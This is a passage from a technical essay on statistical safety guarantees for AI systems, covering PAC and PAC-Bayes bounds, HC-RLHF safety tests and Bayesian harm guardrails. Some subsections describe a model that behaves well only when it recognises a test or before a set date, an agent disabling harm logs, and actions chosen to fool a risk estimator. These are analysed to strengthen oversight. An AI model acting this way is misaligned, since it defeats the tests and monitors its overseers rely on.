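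## Statistical guarantees from finite samples

To use a quantilizer's guarantee, a developer needs an estimate of how much harm the base policy does. Developers usually get one by testing the policy on a sample of cases. A sample can't establish the true failure rate exactly, but statistical theory can bound how far the measured rate is likely to be from it.

### Probably approximately correct

Theorists call such a guarantee *probably approximately correct* (PAC). It has the form

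with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, |true rate − measured rate| ≤ ε.

Here ε is the margin of error, and δ is the chance that the failure rate in the sample differs from the true rate by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that works for any failure rate, if the tests are independent draws from the situations the system will face. For 10,000 tests and δ = 5%, ε is 1.4 percentage points. If a chatbot fails 2% of those tests, its developer can report a true failure rate between 0.6% and 3.4%.

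The 5% is a limit on how often the testing procedure errs, not the chance that this particular system is unsafe. If many developers each drew a fresh sample, at most 5% of them would report a range that excludes the true rate.

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% counts as unsafe, and a system passes a test if it completes 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails 0.1% of the time then has a 5% chance of passing. Now suppose 1,000 systems take the test, of which 990 have that failure rate and 10 never fail. About 49 of the unsafe systems pass, along with all 10 safe ones, so 83% of the systems that pass are unsafe. With 10 unsafe systems and 990 safe ones, only 0.05% of those that pass would be unsafe. The chance that a system is unsafe after passing therefore depends not only on the test but also on how likely the system was to be unsafe beforehand, which is called the Bayesian prior.

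### The arithmetic of rare failures

A system with a true failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance, or about e^(−pn), of passing n independent tests without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.0003 for 10,000 tests.

The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a much higher limit from the same results:

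√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) = √( 3.0 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.012.

Both limits are correct, but Hoeffding's is 40 times higher. It has to work for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. When failures are rare, results vary far less, and Hoeffding's formula doesn't account for this. Getting Hoeffding's limit down to 0.0003 would take about 17 million tests without a failure. A weak guarantee can therefore come from a loose inequality as well as from a lack of data.

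| Tests, no failures | Limit from 3/n | Limit from Hoeffding | Failures per day at the 3/n limit, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.07% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.002% | 1 |

At a billion uses a day, a limit of one failure per million uses still allows 1,000 failures a day. Establishing that limit with 95% confidence takes about 3 million tests with no failures. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests. If a person needs a minute to check each reply, checking 3 million takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer. An automatic checker would reduce this work, but the limit would then apply only to the failures it detects.

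### Bounds that reuse the training data

The 3/n rule requires tests that played no part in building the system. This excludes training data, which a large network can memorize. One way to get a guarantee from training data is to prove a limit that holds for every model the training might have produced. With M possible models, ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's formula becomes ln(M/δ). The PAC-Bayes tutorial's limit for 100 candidate classifiers came from this formula. For a network with millions of weights, M is far too large for this formula to give a useful limit.

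PAC-Bayes bounds give the possible models unequal weights. Before seeing the data, the researcher assigns each model h a prior probability P(h). The bound for a single model is then

true error ≤ training error + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

A common choice is to set a model's prior probability to 2^−b, where b is the number of bits needed to describe the model, so that ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × b. With 300,000 examples, the bound is one percentage point above the training error for an 80-bit description and 96 points above it for an 800,000-bit description. Such a bound is informative only if the model's description is short relative to the amount of data.

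The general form covers a distribution Q over models, from which the system draws a new model for each prediction. The KL divergence between Q and the prior replaces ln(1/P(h)). Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this form to get informative bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Starting from a trained network, they searched for a wide region of nearby weights in which the error stayed low. A wide region needs less precision to describe, so its KL divergence from the prior is smaller. On a two-class version of the MNIST digits, their upper bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%. Bounds from data not used in training were about 3%.

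#### Language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated whole documents as the examples because successive words in a text are not independent. They trained a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million weights by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers that determine the weights, which kept the model's description short. They proved that the token this model rates most likely to come next is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

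Compression made the model much worse. It needed 10.53 bits per token on new text, against 4.35 for an ordinary model of the same design (lower is better), and its output was often ungrammatical. Yet only the compressed model had an informative guarantee. Its guarantee was 12.12 bits, which beats the 15.62 of random guessing, while the ordinary model's was 70.76, which is vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that bounds for compressed models may not hold for the originals. For instance, the informative bound for LLaMA 2 covers a version that stores each weight in 2 bits.

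Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) needed much less compression in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* because they counted tokens instead of documents. They also used an inequality that becomes tighter when the loss varies less from token to token. In a typical case, the true loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, compared with a loss of about 11 for random guessing. In the Pythia family of open models, the bounds improved as the models grew. But the bound keeps each passage of training text fixed and covers only how well the model would predict a fresh draw of the next token. It doesn't cover new passages or text that the model writes.

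#### Fine-tuned models in 2026

A fine-tuned model is easier to describe briefly, because the description only has to cover the change from the base model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The penalty depends on the length of the final model's description, not on how the developer found the model, so they first trained a teacher with no limit on its description. They then trained a much more compressible student to imitate it, and rounded each of the student's few trained numbers to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

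The lower bounds were within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They also exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9–51%. This meets the condition for an improvement claim, L(new) > J(old), if the measurement of the base model is accurate.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner applied the method to safety judges, models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe. Their main reduction in bits came from storing fewer scaling factors. In one 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained numbers took 64 bits, and the scaling factors for its 32 layers took another 512. Using one scaling factor for all the layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80.

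On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled replies, the limits on the judges' error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%. Standard fine-tuning gave vacuous limits on the same data because its judges took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. The short descriptions raised the judges' measured error rates by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with standard fine-tuning.

Both methods require the base model to be independent of the examples used for the bound. If its developer had already trained it on those examples, the description would leave out much of what the model had learned from them. Outsiders can't check whether the model is independent when the original training data are secret.

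If the only goal is to certify a finished model, held-out data usually work better. On the smallest data set that Lamb and colleagues used, which has 792 examples, the simple formula adds 19 percentage points to the training error even for an 80-bit description. Holding out 200 examples and applying Hoeffding's inequality would add 8.7 points to the held-out error, but would leave fewer examples for training.

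#### What the bounds cover

None of these results limits how much harm a model does. A model can predict the next word of a text accurately whether the text is harmless or dangerous, and its accuracy on database queries doesn't show what else it might do with the database. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not capture problems such as bias.

The judges' error rate is a closer measure of harm, but it counts missed harms and false alarms equally. Suppose 10% of the replies a judge sees are harmful. A judge that labels every reply safe would miss all the harmful ones, but its error rate would be 10%, which is below the best limit on BeaverTails.

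The mathematics could bound harm directly by assigning a loss of 1 to a harmful reply and 0 to any other. Someone would have to label the replies correctly, and rare harm would still be difficult to certify. If none of 300,000 replies were harmful, the tighter inequality that Dziugaite and Roy use would give an upper limit of about 0.02% on the rate of harmful replies for an 80-bit model. A fresh test of the same size, also with no harmful replies, would give a limit of 0.001%.

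### An objection to this family of bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds and many older ones use *uniform convergence*, which means proving that training error and true error are close for every model in a set at once, including the trained one. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this approach may never fully explain why large networks work on new data.

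In one experiment, five-layer networks were trained on MNIST samples of different sizes. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by more than 60%, but it made two well-known bounds on that error almost five times larger. The bounds depend on the size of the network's weights, which grew with the amount of data. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

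Nagarajan and Kolter constructed tasks for which training finds classifiers with a true error of at most some small ε. Even when they considered only the classifiers that training would actually produce, the best two-sided uniform convergence bound was at least 1 − ε, and PAC-Bayes bounds were nearly vacuous too. So for a typical training set, another of these classifiers must get nearly all of those examples wrong, although it is right about almost everything else. They explain that the learned boundary between classes is simple overall but has "microscopic complexities".

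In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied that uniform convergence can still help if we apply it to a stand-in model. They split the difference between the trained model's true and training errors into three parts:

(true error of trained model − true error of stand-in)
+ (true error of stand-in − training error of stand-in)
+ (training error of stand-in − training error of trained model).

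Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle line. In one example, a linear model has more parameters than data points and fits noisy data exactly, and no useful uniform bound covers the trained model. The stand-in is the model that training would have produced if the data had no noise, and its middle line shrinks to zero as the problem grows. Another reply, *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021), analyses the trained model directly.

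With the stand-in, uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation, but a developer who has only noisy data can't compute the stand-in. The informative bounds for language models make a similar compromise by covering compressed models. Nagarajan and Kolter's objection doesn't affect a test on fresh data, because such a test evaluates one fixed model and needs no bound over a set of models.

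### High-confidence safety constraints

Fresh data are central to *Seldonian* algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues (2019) described in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*. The user defines undesirable behaviour through a function g, which is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably. The designer must then supply a training algorithm for which

probability that g(returned model) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ.

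An overview from the University of Massachusetts uses the example of predicting students' grades from their entrance exam scores, with data from 43,303 students. A university could define g so that the algorithm may not systematically overestimate one group of applicants and underestimate another. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) reports that earlier algorithms of this kind, for digital marketing, had only the constraint that expected reward must increase with high probability.

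*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the idea to chatbots with a method called HC-RLHF. Like Safe-RLHF, it uses a learned reward model for helpfulness and a learned cost model for harmfulness. The cost model learns from pairs of replies in which people marked the more harmful one. A chatbot counts as safe if its expected cost is at most a threshold τ, so g is the expected cost minus τ.

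#### Choosing a candidate

HC-RLHF reserves some prompts for the safety test. On the rest, it looks for the most helpful model that satisfies

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

The term with K makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic. Training evaluates a long series of models on the same prompts, so it tends to find one that looks safer on those prompts than it is. K is four times the usual statistical margin for a training batch plus twice the margin expected in the safety test. This pessimism makes the candidate more likely to pass the test, but the guarantee does not depend on K.

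#### Testing the candidate

The candidate then answers the reserved prompts, and the cost model scores its replies. From m scores, HC-RLHF computes the upper limit

U = average cost + t × (standard deviation of cost) / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 10%. The candidate passes if U is at most τ. After a "No Solution Found", the developer can collect more data or keep the old model.

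Suppose τ is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 6. With 4,000 prompts, U is −0.08 and the candidate passes. With 1,000 prompts, U is +0.04 and the algorithm rejects it, although the average is the same.

The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the model's true expected cost is above τ while U is at or below τ. In that case U has failed as an upper bound on the expected cost, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof works for any method of choosing the candidate, as long as the method never uses the reserved prompts.

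"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, not the share of returned models that are unsafe. If every candidate is slightly unsafe, up to 10% of them can still pass, and every model the algorithm returns will be unsafe.

#### The assumption of normality

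The formula for U assumes that the average cost is normally distributed. This is reasonable for large samples of ordinary costs, but it can fail badly if harm is rare and severe. Suppose one reply in 10,000 has a cost of 1,000 and every other reply has a cost of −0.05. The expected cost is about +0.05, so the model is unsafe at τ = 0. But the model passes if 4,000 test prompts produce no severe reply, so the chance of returning this unsafe candidate is 67% rather than 10%.

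The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume normality but needs a fixed range for the costs. With costs between −1 and 1,000, it would add 17 to the average cost in this example. The guarantee would be valid, but almost no useful model could pass. Developers could narrow the range by capping the cost, though the capped average would understate severe harms.

#### The experiments

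In one experiment, HC-RLHF trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 10%, and never returned an unsafe model. By the exact version of the 3/n rule, 30 trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the guaranteed 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment is better evidence that the pessimistic training works than that the test can reject a bad model.

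Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe-RLHF, which constrains the average cost without a margin or a final test. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five thresholds, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met the stricter thresholds of −9 and −12. One run per threshold is too few to estimate a failure rate, but a safety margin should produce this result.

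The extra caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's reply more helpful 55 times and Safe-RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29. The remaining comparisons were ties.

#### The learned cost model

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, and the experiments used the same cost model to decide whether a returned chatbot was safe. If the cost model gives a dangerous reply a low score, neither the safety test nor the final evaluation will detect it. Collecting more prompts makes U a more accurate limit on the cost model's scores but does not correct errors in those scores.

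The threshold is also hard to interpret. Adding a constant to every score would not change how well the scores fit the data, as with reward models trained on pairwise choices. Safe-RLHF uses extra training terms to push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves those terms out, so nothing in its training data makes a cost of zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

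Human reviewers could remove both problems by labelling the replies in the safety test. If they found no harmful reply among 4,000, then, with 95% confidence, such reviewers would call fewer than 0.075% of replies harmful. The developer would have to pay for 4,000 careful judgements per test, and the result would still depend on reviewers noticing harm.

### What breaks a statistical guarantee

#### Deployment inputs that differ from the test sample

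All these guarantees assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will face. Suppose a trick makes a chatbot give a harmful answer half the time, and one prompt in 10,000 uses it. The failure rate is 0.005%, and 10,000 test prompts have a 61% chance of producing no failures. If they produce none, the developer reports an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If the trick then spreads online until 2% of prompts use it, the failure rate becomes 1%, although the chatbot has not changed.

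The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, and that harmful prompts may become more common after training. Lamb and colleagues also require the prompt distribution to stay the same, along with the model, system prompt and method of generating replies. If a change to any of these alters the distribution, the limit has to be computed again. In their work on agents, Zhu, Alur and Kang exclude live tools whose behaviour changes over time and environments that differ between training and deployment.

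Zhu, Alur and Kang propose collecting labelled examples from the new distribution and computing a new bound. If the developer chose the model without using these examples, the new bound includes a Hoeffding margin but no penalty for the length of the model's description. With 95% confidence, a margin of two percentage points requires about 3,700 labelled examples, and a margin of one point requires about 15,000. To show that harm is rarer than one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 new replies, none of them harmful. Each time the inputs change again, the developer needs another sample and can collect it only after the change has begun.

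A developer who can bound the change in inputs in advance needs no new data. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so an upper limit of 0.03% becomes 0.3%. This applies the reasoning behind a quantilizer's cap to inputs. Such a bound is hard to justify when users are actively looking for weaknesses. In the example, the trick became 200 times as common, and there would be no limit on the increase for a newly invented trick.

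#### Reusing the test data

Suppose a developer tests 20 unsafe models, each with a 5% chance of passing, and releases the first one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is 64%. The same problem arises when HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" and the developer keeps changing settings and rerunning it until a model passes.

If the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance, the correction raises the limit only modestly. For example, dividing δ by 20 raises the limit after n tests without a failure from 3/n to 6/n. Lamb and colleagues make an equivalent correction when they choose the best of several versions after seeing the data. They add the number of bits needed to record the choice, which is three bits for five versions.

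The correction becomes large if developers use the test results to guide further training, because the number of possible models is then enormous. The test set has effectively become training data, so developers need either a fresh test set or a PAC-Bayes bound, with its penalty for the length of the model's description.

#### A model that behaves differently when tested

If a model can recognize a test, its test results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it finds no sign of a test, and it recognizes all 10,000 test prompts. It will pass every one, however often it misbehaves in deployment. The test prompts contain some clue that ordinary prompts lack, so the two sets come from different distributions.

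If the model overlooks the clue in a share a of the tests, only those tests provide evidence, and the limit on its failure rate in ordinary use becomes

3 / (a × n).

With 10,000 tests and *a* = 1%, the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. The developer would have to know *a*, but a model's own statements about whether it noticed a test are weak evidence if it may be deceptive.

Auditing real use avoids giving the model a clue that it is being tested. Developers record ordinary conversations, choose some at random after the model has replied, and have reviewers label them. The model can't behave differently in the audited conversations, because nobody has chosen them yet when it replies. The 3/n rule then applies to the period the audit covers. However, users are exposed to any harm before the reviewers find it, and the reviewers read private conversations. The audit also can't rule out a later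 change, since a model that misbehaves only after a certain date would pass every audit before then.

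## Bounding the probability of harm from above

Tests and audits show how a system behaved on past inputs, whereas a guardrail checks each action just before the system takes it and blocks the action if the risk is too high. To set one up, a developer needs an upper bound on the probability that an action will cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) proves bounds of this kind. They apply to harm itself, not to a reward or a learned cost, and they limit it from above, as a safety claim requires. They hold only if one of the theories the guardrail considers is true.

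### Theories and their weights

In this work, a theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the world produces observations. It gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. It also gives the probability that harm, which is treated as a yes-or-no event, will follow if the system takes a given action in a given situation.

We get a theory's posterior weight by multiplying its prior weight by the probability the theory gives to the observed data, then rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1. Suppose theories A, B and C start with equal weights, and the data are 2.8 times as probable under A as under B and 14 times as probable under A as under C. The posterior weights are then 70%, 25% and 5%.

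Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly foresees harm. The most pessimistic member's estimate can't be lower than the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit on the probability of harm. But a large committee will have someone who objects to almost anything, so the proofs show how many implausible members we can dismiss without dismissing the right one.

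### Independent observations

The simpler result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, such as random samples from the logs of an unchanging policy. If the list of theories is countable, no two theories are identical, and the true theory has positive prior weight, then the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1. From some number of observations, N, onward, it has the highest weight.

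The guardrail then multiplies each theory's weight, w, by the probability of harm it gives to the proposed action, h. Let T be the theory with the largest product and T* the true theory. Once T* has the highest weight,

w(T*) × h(T*) ≤ w(T) × h(T) ≤ w(T*) × h(T).

Dividing by w(T*) gives h(T*) ≤ h(T), so the true probability of harm is at most the probability under T.

The theorem proves that N exists but not how large it is, so a developer can't tell whether the guarantee has started to apply. Bengio and colleagues note that stronger assumptions about the theories would give a rate.

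### Observations that depend on the agent

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, and its policy changes as it learns. Its observations are therefore not independent draws, and the true theory may never get the highest weight. The more general result instead limits how far the true theory's weight can fall.

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's weight, which never rises on average. Suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory is that it always lands heads. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/2, so the inverse for the true theory is 2. Heads would lower the true theory's weight to 1/3, making the inverse 3. Tails would rule out the rival, making the inverse 1. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average inverse after the flip is 2, the same as before.

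A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight is such a quantity, so with at least 95% probability, the weight never falls below one twentieth of its prior value. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior value.

The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, and

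true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

The developer chooses a threshold, and the guardrail blocks any action whose upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds it. The same δ covers every action at every time, so the developer doesn't need to correct for repeated use of the guardrail, as they would for repeated use of a test set.

### An example with three theories

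Suppose an agent manages a company's computers, and the guardrail blocks actions with more than a 5% risk of harm. The table gives the probability of harm under each theory, along with the weighted average of these probabilities.

| Action | A (weight 70%) | B (weight 25%) | C (weight 5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the web server | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Install an update | 1% | 3% | 30% | 3.0% |
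| Archive old records | 1% | 2% | 60% | 4.2% |
| Delete a duplicate database | 1% | 40% | 10% | 11.2% |

Suppose B is true. With α = 0.5, the set contains only A, and the guardrail allows all four actions, including a deletion with a 40% risk. With α = 0.1, the set contains A and B, and the guardrail blocks only the deletion. With α = 0.01, the set contains all three theories, and the guardrail also blocks the update and the archiving, although their true risks are only 3% and 2%.

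The most convenient setting has a weak guarantee. With equal prior weights of 1/3, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.017. At α = 0.1 the confidence is just under 70%, and at α = 0.5 there is no guarantee. If C were true, archiving the records would have a 60% risk, so the extra caution would matter. The average risk of 4.2% is below the threshold, so only the full set would block it.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't need a set. It is the largest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. For restarting the server, this bound is 42%, compared with 2% from the full set. For deleting the database, it is 600%, which is vacuous.

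### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory with the same prior weight. The agent knows the arms' features and learns about the hidden list from noisy rewards. It tends to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

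If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several risk thresholds. One guardrail used the most pessimistic theory in the set, a second used the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and a third used the weighted average of the theories' harm probabilities. For comparison, a "cheating" guardrail used the true theory.

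With α close to 0, the set-based guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a 10% threshold, early explosions reduced it. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious as the set-based one with a low α.

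Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at the 10% threshold. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The theorem bounds the risk of each action, so a developer must account for the number of actions when setting the threshold.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened. For larger values of α, the set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A developer who checked only how often the estimate was high enough across all actions would have missed these underestimates.

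The theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence here, because each theory has a prior weight of only 1/1,024. The experiment shows how caution trades off against reward, but it doesn't show that the most pessimistic theory works better than an average. It also can't test the theorem's main conditions, because the true theory was always among the 1,024 and exact Bayesian calculations were possible. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes these as toy settings.

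### The prior weight of the truth

If the true theory has no prior weight, the harm bound can fail no matter how much data there is. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior weight swings between two such theories forever, with each repeatedly getting almost all of it. If heads means harm, the guardrail will sometimes report a limit of 40% when the true risk is 50%.

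With independent data, the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. This is only a partial fallback, because a theory can be very close by this measure and still miss a rare harm. The chatbot's one-in-ten-thousand harm, for example, added only about 0.001 to the KL divergence.

A developer could include many theories to make sure the true one is among them. Suppose the theories are all possible computer programs, and a program of b bits has a prior weight of 2^−b. If the true theory is 1,000 bits long, its prior weight is about 10^−301, and 95% confidence requires α to be below about 5 × 10^−303.

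Such a set would contain some absurdly pessimistic theories. One example is the true theory with an added rule that some untried action will cause a disaster. If the rule takes 100 more bits, this theory has about 10^−30 of the true theory's weight, far more than it needs to stay in the set. More data won't remove it until someone tries the action, so the guardrail will block almost anything new.

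Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If the mentor takes the untried action and nothing bad happens, the pessimistic theory loses its weight. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable models of the world and sometimes lets a mentor choose the action instead. In the limit, its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's.

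*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves related results for an agent that returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization risky. The agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks towards zero. Its own optimizing policy also never causes any given event with a short enough description before a mentor has. The mentors must therefore be trustworthy. A computable version of the agent is still future work.

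### Defining and recording harm

The theorem also requires harm to be an event to which every theory assigns a probability. If the developer describes harm in ordinary language, different theories could contain different readings of the description, and the guardrail would then use the most cautious plausible one. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn such a description into a variable with usable probabilities.

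Data about harm usually come from some recording process, such as a log, which an agent might tamper with. Suppose one theory predicts harm as it occurs, and another predicts harm as the log records it. While the log is accurate, no data can distinguish them. If the agent disables the log, later data will favour the theory about what the log records, and the theory about real harm will lose weight.

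For a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until the log first fails. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, this argument does not show that the guardrail can block later ones.

Some definitions of harm, even precise ones, are impossible to enforce without mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a computable guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. This is consistent with the Bayesian bound, which allows the guardrail to block harmless actions.

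### Computing the bound

For a realistic system, nobody can list all the theories or calculate their weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for a pessimistic but plausible theory. They warn that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the weights.

If the search misses the most pessimistic theory, the reported risk may be too low, just as a weak attack understates a classifier's worst-case loss. The agent could make this worse by learning to propose actions whose risk the estimator underestimates.

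*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a model of the world to predict the consequences of a language-model agent's actions. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not consistently improve safety, and the predictions became less reliable over longer periods. Some safety gains persisted even with deliberately corrupted predictions, so the predictions can't have been the only cause. These guardrails did not use the Bayesian bound, but a guardrail that did would also need reliable predictions.

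### Whether the condition assumes the conclusion

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written by language models, raises a more basic objection. To use the bound, a developer must establish that one of the system's theories correctly describes the world in every respect relevant to harm. The draft argues that for a system that operates in many areas of life, this amounts to showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem.

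The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a developer can include the true theory without knowing which one it is. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use theories of any length, written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and give shorter ones more prior weight. They argue that this class can express every known scientific model. The developer can choose it without first deciding which actions are safe.

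The reply works for the theorem, but the objection still matters for practical systems. To choose α, the developer must still assume some limit on the length of the true theory, and a generous limit leads to the extreme caution described above. A real guardrail would also use a neural network of limited size, which can't represent every program. Someone would need separate evidence that the network recognizes the relevant hazards, for instance by checking its estimates against accidents left out of its training data.

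### From the worst case to the average

Later work by Bengio's group has moved away from the most pessimistic theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, and suggests using it as a guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all plausible explanations. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, expects it to oversee AI agents.

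An average is easier to estimate and blocks fewer harmless actions, but it is not an upper bound on the true risk. The true risk can be as high as the average divided by the true theory's weight. In the three-theory example, archiving the records has an average risk of 4.2%, and C has a weight of 5%. If C is true, the true risk can therefore be at most 84%, and it is 60%.

The 2026 paper describes how to train such a predictor. Its training data separate facts from claims, so "the author wrote that X" does not count as evidence that X must be true. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer.

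At low risks, a limit of about 0.7 on this rise lets each answer roughly double the probability of harm. Ten such answers could raise it about a thousandfold. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that, with ideal predictions, the guardrail keeps the total increase within an acceptable limit. They do not derive this from the rule for single answers.

#### The 2026 theorem

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of harm too much even with the guardrail in place:

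probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by their training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion.

Nobody can currently calculate either number for a real system. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misses 100 dangerous moments for each of 100 users. If each miss had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

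Bengio and colleagues say that this is only a heuristic and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single blind spot, such as underrating the danger whenever a user sounds calm, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one untrained predictor in a thousand in some group had such a blind spot, R would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for dangerous predictors experimentally, which could show that R is large but could not by itself prove that R is small.

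The theorem also measures the probability of harm under the ideal posterior average, whereas the 2024 bound measures it under the true theory. The theorem therefore doesn't need the true theory to be on the list, but it doesn't limit the true probability of harm. If the training data contain too little information about some hazard, a predictor could count as safe and still cause harm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents itself as a formal safety case. The case covers only danger from a predictor's own goals, not from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could provide guarantees for a trained agent. The paper leaves safety cases for agents built on the predictor to future work.

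## What a proof adds to a safety case

LawZero presents its theorem as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted it, and AI developers are starting to. A lower-bound theorem can support one step of such an argument, but the other steps need separate evidence.

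### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

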